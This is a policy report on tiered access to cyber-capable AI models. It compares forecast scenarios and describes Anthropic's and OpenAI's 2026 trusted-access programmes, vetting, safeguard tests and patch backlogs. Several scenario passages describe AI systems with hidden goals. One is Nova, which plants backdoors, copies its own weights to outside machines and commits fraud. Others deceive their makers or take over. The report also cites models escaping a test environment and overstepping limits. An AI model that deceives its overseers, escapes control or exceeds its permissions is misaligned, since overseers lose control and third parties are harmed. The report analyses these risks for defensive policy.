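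Take-Off is the scenario with explicit tiers, and its access score is 2. By 2030 the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the government, which controls the most advanced systems. The US government gets them first, the other Five Eyes countries get limited access several months later, and the public gets them several months after that. The public is around six months behind overall, so each step presumably takes about three months. Notable developers have stopped publishing weights to guard them and to reduce misuse.

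The tiers in Take-Off never break down. Officials give the leading system control over critical infrastructure because they fear falling behind China, unaware that it has developed hidden goals. The Government Office for Science adds that after 2030 the US might stop releasing its best systems to the public or to allies, which would turn tiered access into lockdown. Take-Off and *AI 2027* share many details, including the late and limited help for the Five Eyes and the fear that a small lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenceless". They are probably not independent, so their agreement about who gets access first should not count as two separate forecasts.

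In the Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies supply most of the world with AI, and open-weight models lag about 18 months behind. The companies sell to nearly anyone who can pay, at prices low enough for most uses, although continued access to the most advanced systems sometimes depends on a country's political alignment. The lag would allow a great deal of defensive work if somebody organised it, but in the scenario highly capable open-weight models still significantly help attackers when they arrive.

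Access to the most capable systems is also limited in Augmented Growth, but by a shortage of computing power. Defence does well in this future, mainly because dangerous incidents have led allied countries to agree on common safety standards.

AI is about equally capable in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, with a score of 1 in both. In Slow Burn, open-weight models have partly caught up, and defenders keep pace with attackers because AI helps them find and fix flaws. In Open Frontier, open-weight models have nearly caught up, and attackers are generally ahead, with criminal groups running automated campaigns that last for weeks. Comparing the two does not test the effect of open diffusion, because the Government Office for Science chose these outcomes to make the futures contrast and did not derive them from the difference in access. Open Frontier also has worse international relations and less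 cautious use of AI, and either could explain the extra attacks.

### The Centre for Future Generations' endings

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and whether one dominant actor or many competing actors develop it. CFG lists the assumptions behind each scenario separately, which makes it easier to see why access develops as it does.

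In the Plateau scenario, AI progress slows and open-weight models flourish. In one ending, "A bright winter", these models spread without a disaster. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services adopt good AI defences. Models are too weak to design a new biological weapon.

The other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", follows a company that tries to restrict a model while publishing its weights. The leading developer, FrontierAI, builds a much more reliable agent in 2027. Four months later OmniAI, an open-weight company, matches it and finds that its model can uncover obscure software flaws. OmniAI publishes the weights with built-in protection against malicious fine-tuning, but withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. Users quickly write the missing software, much as they did with DialoGPT. By December a research group has removed the protection without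 making the model worse, and uncensored versions spread online. Criminals use them to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

By mid-2028, makers of closed models are selling stronger systems for cyber defence, and smaller businesses under constant attack have to buy them. These defenders get their best tools about half a year after the attackers get theirs. OmniAI warned everyone to improve their security when the protection failed, but few people listened. Nobody had given the likely victims the model, or any help, in the months OmniAI spent deciding how to release it.

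In the Big AI scenario, access depends on commercial strategy. Under pressure from investors, OmniAI sells its best models and publishes only smaller or older ones. The US then restricts large open-weight models. In the ending "Silicon blackmail", two of the five dominant American companies suspend their European operations because of regulation. The remaining three have become so important to Europe's economy that they can pressure its regulators by threatening to leave. When Brussels refuses to weaken its rules, they begin suspending services across the EU. Even a trustworthy European hospital or security firm would lose its tools because of a trade dispute.

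In the Diplomacy scenario, a government controls release. Around New Year 2027, FrontierAI lets the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, test its new model, Nova. Officials worry that the model could speed up the creation of pathogens and ask for a delay. Nova reaches the public in September, under conditional approval. The months in between go to testing, and CFG does not describe anyone using them to strengthen defences.

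Nova then escapes. It had put hidden entry points into FrontierAI's systems months earlier, while helping engineers improve security. After the release, a user asks it to make quick profits by trading cryptocurrency. A copy running on a less secure outside server finds one of these entry points, copies its weights to rented machines and starts committing fraud. It makes around $140,000 before the company and the US military's cyber command shut it down. The testers had looked for ways people might misuse the model and missed what it had already done as a trusted tool inside the company.

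In this scenario, the US and China have agreed by 2029 to let their companies keep developing stronger models but not release them publicly, and to ban open-weight models above a certain size. This is close to lockdown, and the scenario has two possible endings.

In "Licensed utopia", researchers make models much harder to misuse, and both countries partly lift the ban. Companies may run their newest models, but only in their most secure data centres, which also serve defence departments and national security agencies that are preparing for cyberwarfare. Ordinary customers get little access, at very high prices. Researchers then develop a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving them, and dozens of countries sign a treaty. Companies can freely develop models up to a set level of capability but need a licence to go further, with inspections and strict security. Member countries review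 the level every year. In September 2032 they raise it, and the public gets models that licensed companies had been holding back. This happens about three and a half years after the first ban on new releases, a far longer delay than any in *AI 2027*.

The arrangement in "Licensed utopia" comes under attack but survives. A country outside the treaty tries to steal a licensed company's weights and fails, although two researchers have been blackmailed into giving away important research secrets. The members suspend new licences and tighten security. The EU proposes moving the models into public data centres so that even companies can use them only through an interface, but the companies object that they need the weights to innovate. CFG leaves this dispute unsettled and notes that many people worry about the power of the licensed firms. The arrangement's success also depends on the method for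 detecting deception, without which governments might have secured models they could not trust.

"Unstable pause", the other ending, has the same ban on public releases, but safety research falls behind. University researchers and safety institutes outside the US lose access to the companies' best models, which they are trying to make safe. The offensive overhang in the last section harmed hospitals and volunteers in the same way. A ban on public release needs an exception for safety researchers, and the two governments did not include one.

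### Scheme C and the coalition of April 2026

Apart from the safety experts in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, vetted defenders barely feature in these scenarios. They are, however, central to the May 2025 IAPS proposal on differential access. Its strictest scheme, Scheme C, gives a capability only to a small coalition of "keystone defenders", the organisations whose security many others depend on. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing.

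The broad design matches what happened, in that a developer judged a model too dangerous for general release and chose a limited group of outside organisations to use it for defence. *AI 2027* was less accurate on this point. In its scenario, OpenBrain releases its hacking-capable model to the public in early 2026 and first withholds a model in January 2027, and the outsiders who learn about the withheld model are government officials. In reality, a major developer restricted such a model about nine months earlier and gave it to different people.

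This is only modest evidence for the IAPS proposal. IAPS was recommending a policy rather than predicting one, and people who recommend a policy may help bring it about. The match also covers only who got the model. IAPS wanted such a coalition so that defenders could prepare before attackers had similar tools, and the coalition's existence does not show that they did. In the terms of the worked example, Project Glasswing gives its members a head start (H), but we cannot tell from that how long they take to organise (d) or how quickly they fix things (h).

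### What open-weight models would change

In *AI 2027*, an open-weight model matches OpenBrain's older product in early 2026, and after that open-weight models play no part in the plot. This is a serious gap in a story about access. OpenBrain can release Agent-3-mini in relative safety because it controls the servers. In the story, the US government thinks terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. Yet several competitors are only three to nine months behind, and the plot depends on all of them keeping the weights of comparable models secret, and on DeepCent doing the same with the model it stole.

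Kokotajlo and his co-authors could reply that at the speed they describe, an open-weight model would soon be out of date. In their scenario, OpenBrain is making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month by June 2027, so a published model from the previous winter would have little effect on the race with China. That is a good reply about who leads, but a much weaker one about misuse, which, as Toner argues, mostly requires only a fixed level of capability.

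Not all scenarios share this omission. Open Frontier and "Decentralised mayhem" both depend on open-weight models. But the assumed lag of open-weight models varies widely between scenarios, and it largely determines whether a head start could work. In "Decentralised mayhem" an open-weight company catches up in four months, while in Transformation Economy the lag is about 18 months. At the invented repair rates from the last section, defenders with early access to the model would fix 34% of systems in four months and about 90% in 18 months, so a difference in this assumption alone could lead two authors to opposite conclusions about tiered access.

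Take-Off avoids the problem by assuming that notable developers stop publishing weights. The Government Office for Science notes that China has become the leader in open-weight systems since 2025, so Chinese developers would have to stop too. In the scenario, China nationalises its AI industry, which makes this more plausible than it would be with many independent Chinese companies, each gaining customers abroad by giving its models away.

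### A phase or a lasting arrangement?

The table compares the main cases. The head starts are stated by the authors or calculated from their dates. Most measure how long some group is ahead of the public, because the authors rarely say when attackers catch up.

| Scenario | Who gets the strongest models first | Head start | What goes wrong | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | OpenBrain and senior US officials | About 1 month over China for Agent-2; 4 months over the public for Agent-3, which the public gets in a weaker version | China steals Agent-2; later models deceive their users | AI systems take over and kill nearly everyone |
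| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A committee of executives and officials | About 1 month over the public, which gets a smaller model | The tiers hold, but few people control them | Peace with China and concentrated power |
| Government Office for Science, Take-Off | The US government, then the Five Eyes | About 6 months for the US over the public | The leading system has hidden goals | An arms race, with AI in control of critical systems |
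| Government Office for Science, Transformation Economy | Paying customers, subject to politics | Open-weight models are about 18 months behind | Open-weight models still help attackers | Two dominant US companies and high unemployment |
| Government Office for Science, Open Frontier | Almost everyone | Little or none | Attackers outpace defenders | Widespread misuse and strong competition |
| CFG, "Decentralised mayhem" | Everyone, with some parts withheld | None; small firms get strong defences about 6 months late | Users remove the safeguards | Constant vigilance |
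| CFG, "Licensed utopia" | Licensed companies and security agencies | About 3.5 years over the public | Spies steal secrets but not the weights | Fast growth under a treaty, with a few powerful firms |

In this literature, tiered access is mostly a temporary phase for each model. A company or government has the model for some months, and then competition, a safety case or a vote opens it to the public. "Licensed utopia" comes closest to making tiered access a lasting arrangement, with rules for deciding when to widen access and a treaty to enforce them. In Take-Off, an intermediate case, each model reaches the public after about six months, but by then the government has a newer one, so the public is always behind.

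Whether this kind of staged access helps defenders depends on what the first users do with it. If the US government used its six months in Take-Off to secure power grids and hospital systems, at home and in allied countries, the public release would be much less dangerous. The Government Office for Science instead describes the partnership using its lead to gain a larger lead and to make military procurement decisions. OpenBrain uses copies of Agent-4 to find and patch flaws in its own network, but the story does not show anyone doing this for the rest of the country.

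Differential access is therefore better developed in policy proposals than in scenarios. The IAPS proposal describes who should get a model and why, but a scenario would also have to follow the browser maker, the water company and the criminal gang month by month, and show whether the defenders were ready before the attackers. None of the scenarios above does this, and they focus more on theft, rivalry between states and models that deceive their makers, which could erase the defenders' head start even if everyone given early access deserved it.

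## How do today's trusted-access programmes work?

The IAPS proposal of May 2025 is a guide for developers deciding which defenders should get a dangerous model, and under what controls. It explains the reasoning behind most of the choices made by the companies that ran trusted-access programmes in 2026, though they did not follow it step by step.

### Matching the model to the defender

IAPS sets out three approaches, which become stricter as a model's cyber abilities become more dangerous. Under Promote Access, the developer makes the model widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it, such as by offering early access or funding. This suits modest abilities. It also suits abilities that open-weight models already have, because restricting those would mostly hold back defenders. Under Manage Access, the developer checks who its users are and decides which abilities each one gets.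 Under Deny by Default, only a few selected defenders get the model, and at the extreme only the developer and governments do. IAPS warns that Manage Access takes a lot of administration and that Deny by Default gives up much of the benefit of wider use.

The choice also depends on the defender. IAPS rates defenders by maturity (how securely they can use a powerful model) and criticality (how much other people depend on them). More capable models need more mature users. In one of IAPS's examples, a developer with a potentially high-risk system gives controlled access to security providers, infrastructure operators and software suppliers, but not to small businesses or the public.

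A browser maker scores highly on both measures. A small water company may supply a whole town but have no staff who can run an AI agent safely, so the maturity rule can exclude an organisation that badly needs help. IAPS treats these "low-maturity critical actors" as a separate group. Its Scheme A would help them indirectly, by giving start-ups and established suppliers early access and financial incentives to build security products for infrastructure.

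Scheme B would let many independent researchers use abilities such as exploit writing, under monitoring, to protect open-source software. Scheme C, the small coalition of keystone defenders, still counts as Manage Access. Scheme D is the strictest of the four and the only one under Deny by Default. The model's owner, perhaps a government, lets almost nobody use it and stages realistic attacks on other organisations' systems to show them their weaknesses.

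IAPS said developers could mix the three approaches. Anthropic and OpenAI now do this with a single model by varying its safeguards by user group.

### Anthropic's route

Anthropic started with something close to Scheme C. In early April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing to search their own code for flaws. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google were among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including operators in power, water and healthcare and many suppliers whose code other organisations run. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to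 meet its security requirements before they could use the model. These criteria are close to IAPS's criticality and maturity.

Anthropic limited access to a small group, but wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it was working to release Mythos-level abilities generally. It lacked safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and as far as it knew, no other developer had them either.

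By August, Anthropic was selling one model under two names. As its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes, Claude Fable 5 was broadly available but blocked dual-use cyber work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer blocks and went to Glasswing members. A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models.

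In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into one programme with three tiers. All three include Mythos models, and they differ in what the safeguards let through:

- Defense Access covers investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software.
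- Red Team Access adds penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and the writing of exploits. Only organisations can apply.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. It is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

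Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier, Specialized Access, without new approval for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Anthropic chose these members because so many people run their software, whereas new applicants to the tier must show that they test dangerous systems and that Red Team Access is too limited for the work.

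### OpenAI's route

OpenAI began with a broader scheme for verifying security workers, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it opened in February 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) had reported that the company's models were improving quickly at capture-the-flag challenges, with scores rising from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. These challenges are hacking puzzles with a hidden answer to retrieve. OpenAI followed the scheme with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model adapted for security work.

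OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* set out three levels of access for the next model, GPT-5.5. Ordinary users got the model with standard safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was for authorised attack work such as exploit development. In May, individuals as well as companies could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Star's *The AI wars are having a surprising cybersecurity benefit. Here’s how* (2026). At that time, Anthropic's customers could scan their code with a tool that ran on Opus 4.7, but Mythos was still limited to Glasswing members.

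In August OpenAI reorganised access under its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue, the tier OpenAI recommends to most defenders, offered the company's general models with looser safeguards. Daybreak Red gave approved users specialised models, including a new one called GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The next general model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level, if suitably equipped, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI still released Astra broadly in September but, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported, did not give all users equal access to its cyber abilities.

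On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research and also rated Critical. The first users were selected Daybreak Red customers, including security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers and promised them the new model "over the coming weeks", as NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported. At the end of November, GPT-6 Cyber still required separate approval.

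The table shows both companies' tiers around the end of November 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Models with looser safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | The same | Authorised penetration testing, exploit writing |
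| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | The same | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws and patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The Blue models, plus GPT-6 Astra, later general models and the Cyber models | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research |

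Google is a customer in one of these programmes and competes with both companies. It joined Glasswing at the start and has its own AI agent, Big Sleep, for finding software flaws. International Business Times lists it with Anthropic as a rival to OpenAI for security customers.

### Checking the applicant

Penetration testers and criminals make many of the same requests. Escape, a security company that joined Anthropic's programme, describes building attack tools as "the whole platform". A filter based only on the content of a request cannot distinguish such a company from a criminal gang, so the developer has to find out who is asking.

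Trusted-access programmes start by checking applicants' identities. For its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and an account owner or administrator has to apply. OpenAI also verifies identities, and since September 2026 it has required individuals in Daybreak to use a hardware security key, a small device that prevents someone from logging in with only a stolen password.

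For the higher tiers, Anthropic also wants a professional record. A company with its own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must show that it runs a serious security programme, either with a recognised certificate or with a scheme that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least 12 months. It must also name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A specialist testing firm needs only one item from a short list, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of known flaws. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference.

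These requirements would stop most amateurs and small-time criminals. They are a much weaker obstacle to an intelligence agency, which could register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. Anthropic reduces this risk by preferring evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Some requirements still depend on the applicant's word. For Red Team Access, for example, organisations attest that they have the necessary security controls, such as background checks and company-managed devices.

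Vetting takes time that defenders may not have. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it during the review.

Anthropic checks the organisation more closely than the people in it. On its Team plan, Defense Access switches on for every user, and a company cannot limit it to security staff. Red Team Access is stricter, because the company can add only people from the team it named, and they must all meet the tier's requirements. If the company exceeds 75 users on Anthropic's developer platform, all its teams there lose access until it is back under the limit.

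### Controls during use

A developer has two main ways to stop a model from helping with a request. It can train the model to refuse, or it can run separate programs called classifiers, which check the traffic and block what they recognise as dangerous. Classifiers are easier to adjust for one customer, because the developer can change them without changing the model.

OpenAI's August 2026 tiers loosen restrictions in two ways. Daybreak Blue removed the separate filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused many requests because of its training. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a sample request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with the filters on and with Blue access, and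 the older GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused.

Anthropic sets its classifiers differently for each tier. Even for users with Red Team Access, Anthropic blocks actions in real time if they could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware. It bans the mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose in every tier. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a security researcher gets no extra help with biology. OpenAI has a separate restricted model for biology, GPT-Rosalind.

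OpenAI also keeps the looser safeguards off by default. After approval, an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app a user then switches it on for a request. OpenAI forbids companies from extending the looser safeguards to their customers, and these steps keep a company from doing so by accident when its website sends customers' questions to an OpenAI model.

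Several controls limit what an outsider can do with a stolen login. People without approval have already used Mythos. Software often connects to a model with an API key, a long password that a program sends with each request. Anthropic's Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it allows no lasting keys. By default, OpenAI accepts programmed requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so a thief who copied a security firm's key would also need to send requests through that firm's network. This doesn't stop a dishonest employee, who is already on that network.

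Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that gets past the other controls. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of joining so it can look for signs of misuse, and people review the alerts from its automated systems. This means customers with sensitive code must trust the developer with records of their weaknesses. Anthropic therefore exempts some organisations that already have an agreement against retention, and plans to let others keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI does not include a no-retention agreement with Daybreak, and an organisation that has one must set up a separate arrangement for safety checks to use GPT-6 Cyber.

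Developers can also withdraw access. Anthropic can narrow or end it at its discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it may remove a member who serves outside customers without approval. OpenAI is retiring an entire model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it now offers only to customers who already had it and will remove from its API in February 2027.

All these controls are designed on the assumption that the danger comes from the user, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of an online code repository. A vetted penetration tester could likewise set an agent to work on one network and find that it had attacked another. OpenAI now urges Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. It also tested both Cyber models without the safety instructions it adds in normal use. By its count,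 the older GPT-5.6-Cyber overstepped its limits in 5.51% of the graded runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in only 0.07%. The new model's training included a simulation of the summer incident, so it may do better on tests that resemble the incident than on unfamiliar systems.

### Selling the results without the model

A developer can also help defenders without giving them direct access to the restricted model. Anthropic argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards harm. Since August, its business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 scans in Claude Security. The customer picks a codebase and gets a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask the model to write an exploit.

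Anthropic's partners can offer managed services, in which their staff use the model and send customers only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Partners can also sell defensive tools whose users neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers send their own requests to the model. OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak approval covers only internal work, and companies that want to serve customers have to use a separate partner programme.

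This is roughly what IAPS had in mind with Scheme A, and it suits the small water company better than an account of its own. Some risk remains, because a list of flaws in widely used software helps attackers as well as the software's maintainer, even without an exploit attached. Anthropic says Claude Security is for code that the customer owns, but ownership is hard to establish for open-source code, since anyone may copy it.

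### What the safeguard tests show

Anthropic used CyScenarioBench to test whether its tiers restrict attacks. Each task in the benchmark requires a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the benchmark as an offensive evaluation suite, so safeguards should block its tasks unless the user has permission to attack. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges and five attempts at each, with the safeguards set as they would be for each group.

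| Access | Trials with a block | Trials completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model's success rate was 67.6% with no safeguards and 68% with Red Team Access, so the Red Team safeguards did not reduce its success on this test. Authorised testers want that level of access, but if a criminal obtained such an account, the only defences would be monitoring, account security and the live blocks on the most destructive acts.

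Defense Access greatly reduced successful attacks, but four of 50 trials (8%) still succeeded, and an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 57% of the time. The real figure could be much lower if the four successes came from one or two easy challenges, or much higher if an attacker learns how to phrase requests. The developer may also notice repeated blocks and close the account. In the other 46 trials the safeguards intervened "at some point", so the model may have done useful work for an attacker before then.

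The result is limited in two other ways. Anthropic ran the test on Opus 5.5, but members of every tier can also use Mythos models. The test also consisted only of attacks, so it did not measure how often the safeguards interrupt honest defensive work. Anthropic warns approved users that some permitted tasks may still be refused or blocked.

OpenAI wrote a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting round a login, and measured how often its models complied, not whether they succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests under standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Removing the filters for Blue users made almost no difference to these requests because the refusals trained into the model remained. Blue helps with more ordinary defensive work, which this evaluation did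 not test.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model, outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol on only some tests. It was better at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best on a harder benchmark that limits the number of steps. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher on finding flaws and writing them up, possibly because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports. For much of the work, approved users benefit mainly from getting fewer refusals.

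OpenAI's and Anthropic's percentages are not comparable, since complying with a request is easier than completing an operation. But both show a large gap between the tier for defenders and the tier for authorised attackers, so most of the risk lies in deciding who belongs in the upper tier.

### How wide should the circle be?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how widely to grant access. Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to its strongest model, while OpenAI invited individuals to apply for access to its specialised model. OpenAI argued that attackers would soon use such abilities at scale, so the developer should equip trusted defenders "everywhere" first. It accepted that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, but considered wide access crucial to speeding up defence.

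A programme with more members is more likely to include someone dishonest or careless. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing the model or losing control of an account. The chance of at least one such case is 18% with 200 members and over 99% with 5,000. A developer with thousands of members therefore has to expect some misuse and be able to detect it quickly, while one with 200 may well avoid it for a while. How much this matters depends on the harm one bad account can do before the developer closes it. If that account could be used to complete an attack on a power grid, even a small programme is risky.

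The benefit of adding members depends on whether the flaws are in shared software or in one organisation's own systems. One patch from a browser maker protects everyone who installs it, so a few dozen well-chosen organisations can fix many of the flaws in shared software. This is the reason to start with organisations whose code many others run. But a hospital's badly configured server or forgotten login exists only in that hospital, and Microsoft and Google will not find it by scanning their own code. Somebody has to test that hospital's network, and far more organisations need such testing than Glasswing could admit. A small membership therefore makes sense in the early months, when shared code is the priority, but less sense later.

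Many defenders outside the upper tiers met high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In November, some researchers said that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relayed from TechCrunch. The disadvantage they describe is the offensive overhang again. Their complaint is strongest where open-weight models can do what Blue forbids. Where those models cannot, loosening Blue would give some attackers a new ability.

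Since then the two companies' approaches have become more alike. Anthropic opened Mythos models to verified individuals in October. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but it no longer accepts individual applications for Red, and it gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a small group, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. The programmes' sizes are hard to compare because OpenAI counts people, whereas Glasswing's 200 or so members were organisations, some with very large security teams.

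Anthropic currently gives independent researchers more generous access than OpenAI in one respect, because Defense Access adjusts safeguards for defensive work on Mythos 5.2, part of Anthropic's most capable line. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol but keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models. This advantage may not last, since the rules change with nearly every release. It also doesn't guarantee researchers more help, because Anthropic's safeguards still blocked most of the attack tests at the Defense Access tier.

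Both companies are also trying to reach organisations that need more than an approved account. In *Daybreak*, OpenAI commits $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, for which state and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security in August. In October Anthropic (2026) added free regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends its engineers to work on site with the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Credits pay for running a model, but a water company with one IT employee also needs somebody who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm and knows when it is safe to shut down a pump to fix it.

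## What do defenders achieve with early access?

Between April and July 2026, partners in Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic found another 5,500 between April and October by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of these flaws are rated critical or high severity. The real total is probably larger, because Anthropic had data from only some of its partners.

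Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed a patch for it. To judge how much early access helps defenders, we would need to know how many of the flaws found have been patched on users' systems. Anthropic's public count for open-source software only goes as far as released patches, and it shows long delays even in reaching that stage.

### From discovery to an installed patch

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw made it possible to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a criminal could have set up a fake bank site that looked genuine. Because models also report flaws that don't exist, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem before writing a report for the maintainers. They also judge how serious it is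 and check whether a fix already exists. The maintainers then write and test a patch and publish a new version, as wolfSSL's have done. Each manufacturer that built wolfSSL into a router or a camera still has to put the new version into its own software, and the device's owner, who probably doesn't know it contains wolfSSL, has to install the update.

The table compares Anthropic's open-source totals from November and May. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026), and the May figures come from its update that month and a copy on a mailing list at Openwall (2026), an open-source security site.

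| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Flaws with a released patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

Checking causes the first long delay. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them as real, but at least 28,000 others were still waiting for a review or a report. Anthropic lists only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws as reported to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, but Anthropic says many are waiting because of limited capacity. It also sends many findings to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at their request. This is faster but leaves the checking to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

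Writing the patches takes longer still. Anthropic said in May that the number of patches was low because most reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period, it had probably missed some patches released without a public notice, and the people doing the repairs were already overloaded.

The first reason no longer applies to the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have been open in November. The worked example assumed that defenders halve the number of exposed systems every five months. For these open-source reports, halving the number of open flaws takes at least seven and a half months, counting released patches, not installed ones. The comparison is rough because some reports are false alarms, maintainers decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing, and Anthropic may not have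 counted every patch. Fewer dangerous flaws therefore remain open than the totals suggest.

The backlog is also growing. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Anthropic said in May that flaws rated critical or high took two weeks on average to patch. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported, and the average can include only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slow cases.

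Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports. Anthropic is our only source for this, but it has little reason to invent the complaint. Maintainers have had some help. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the security firm Trail of Bits put its entire research organisation to work on 19 open-source projects as part of an OpenAI effort. By comparison, Anthropic has reported flaws in 680 projects.

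Companies that repair their own code move much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They had paid staff with authority to change the code, so they didn't have to report flaws to an outsider and wait. Early access did not contribute to this result, because the customers were using Opus 4.7, which was already generally available.

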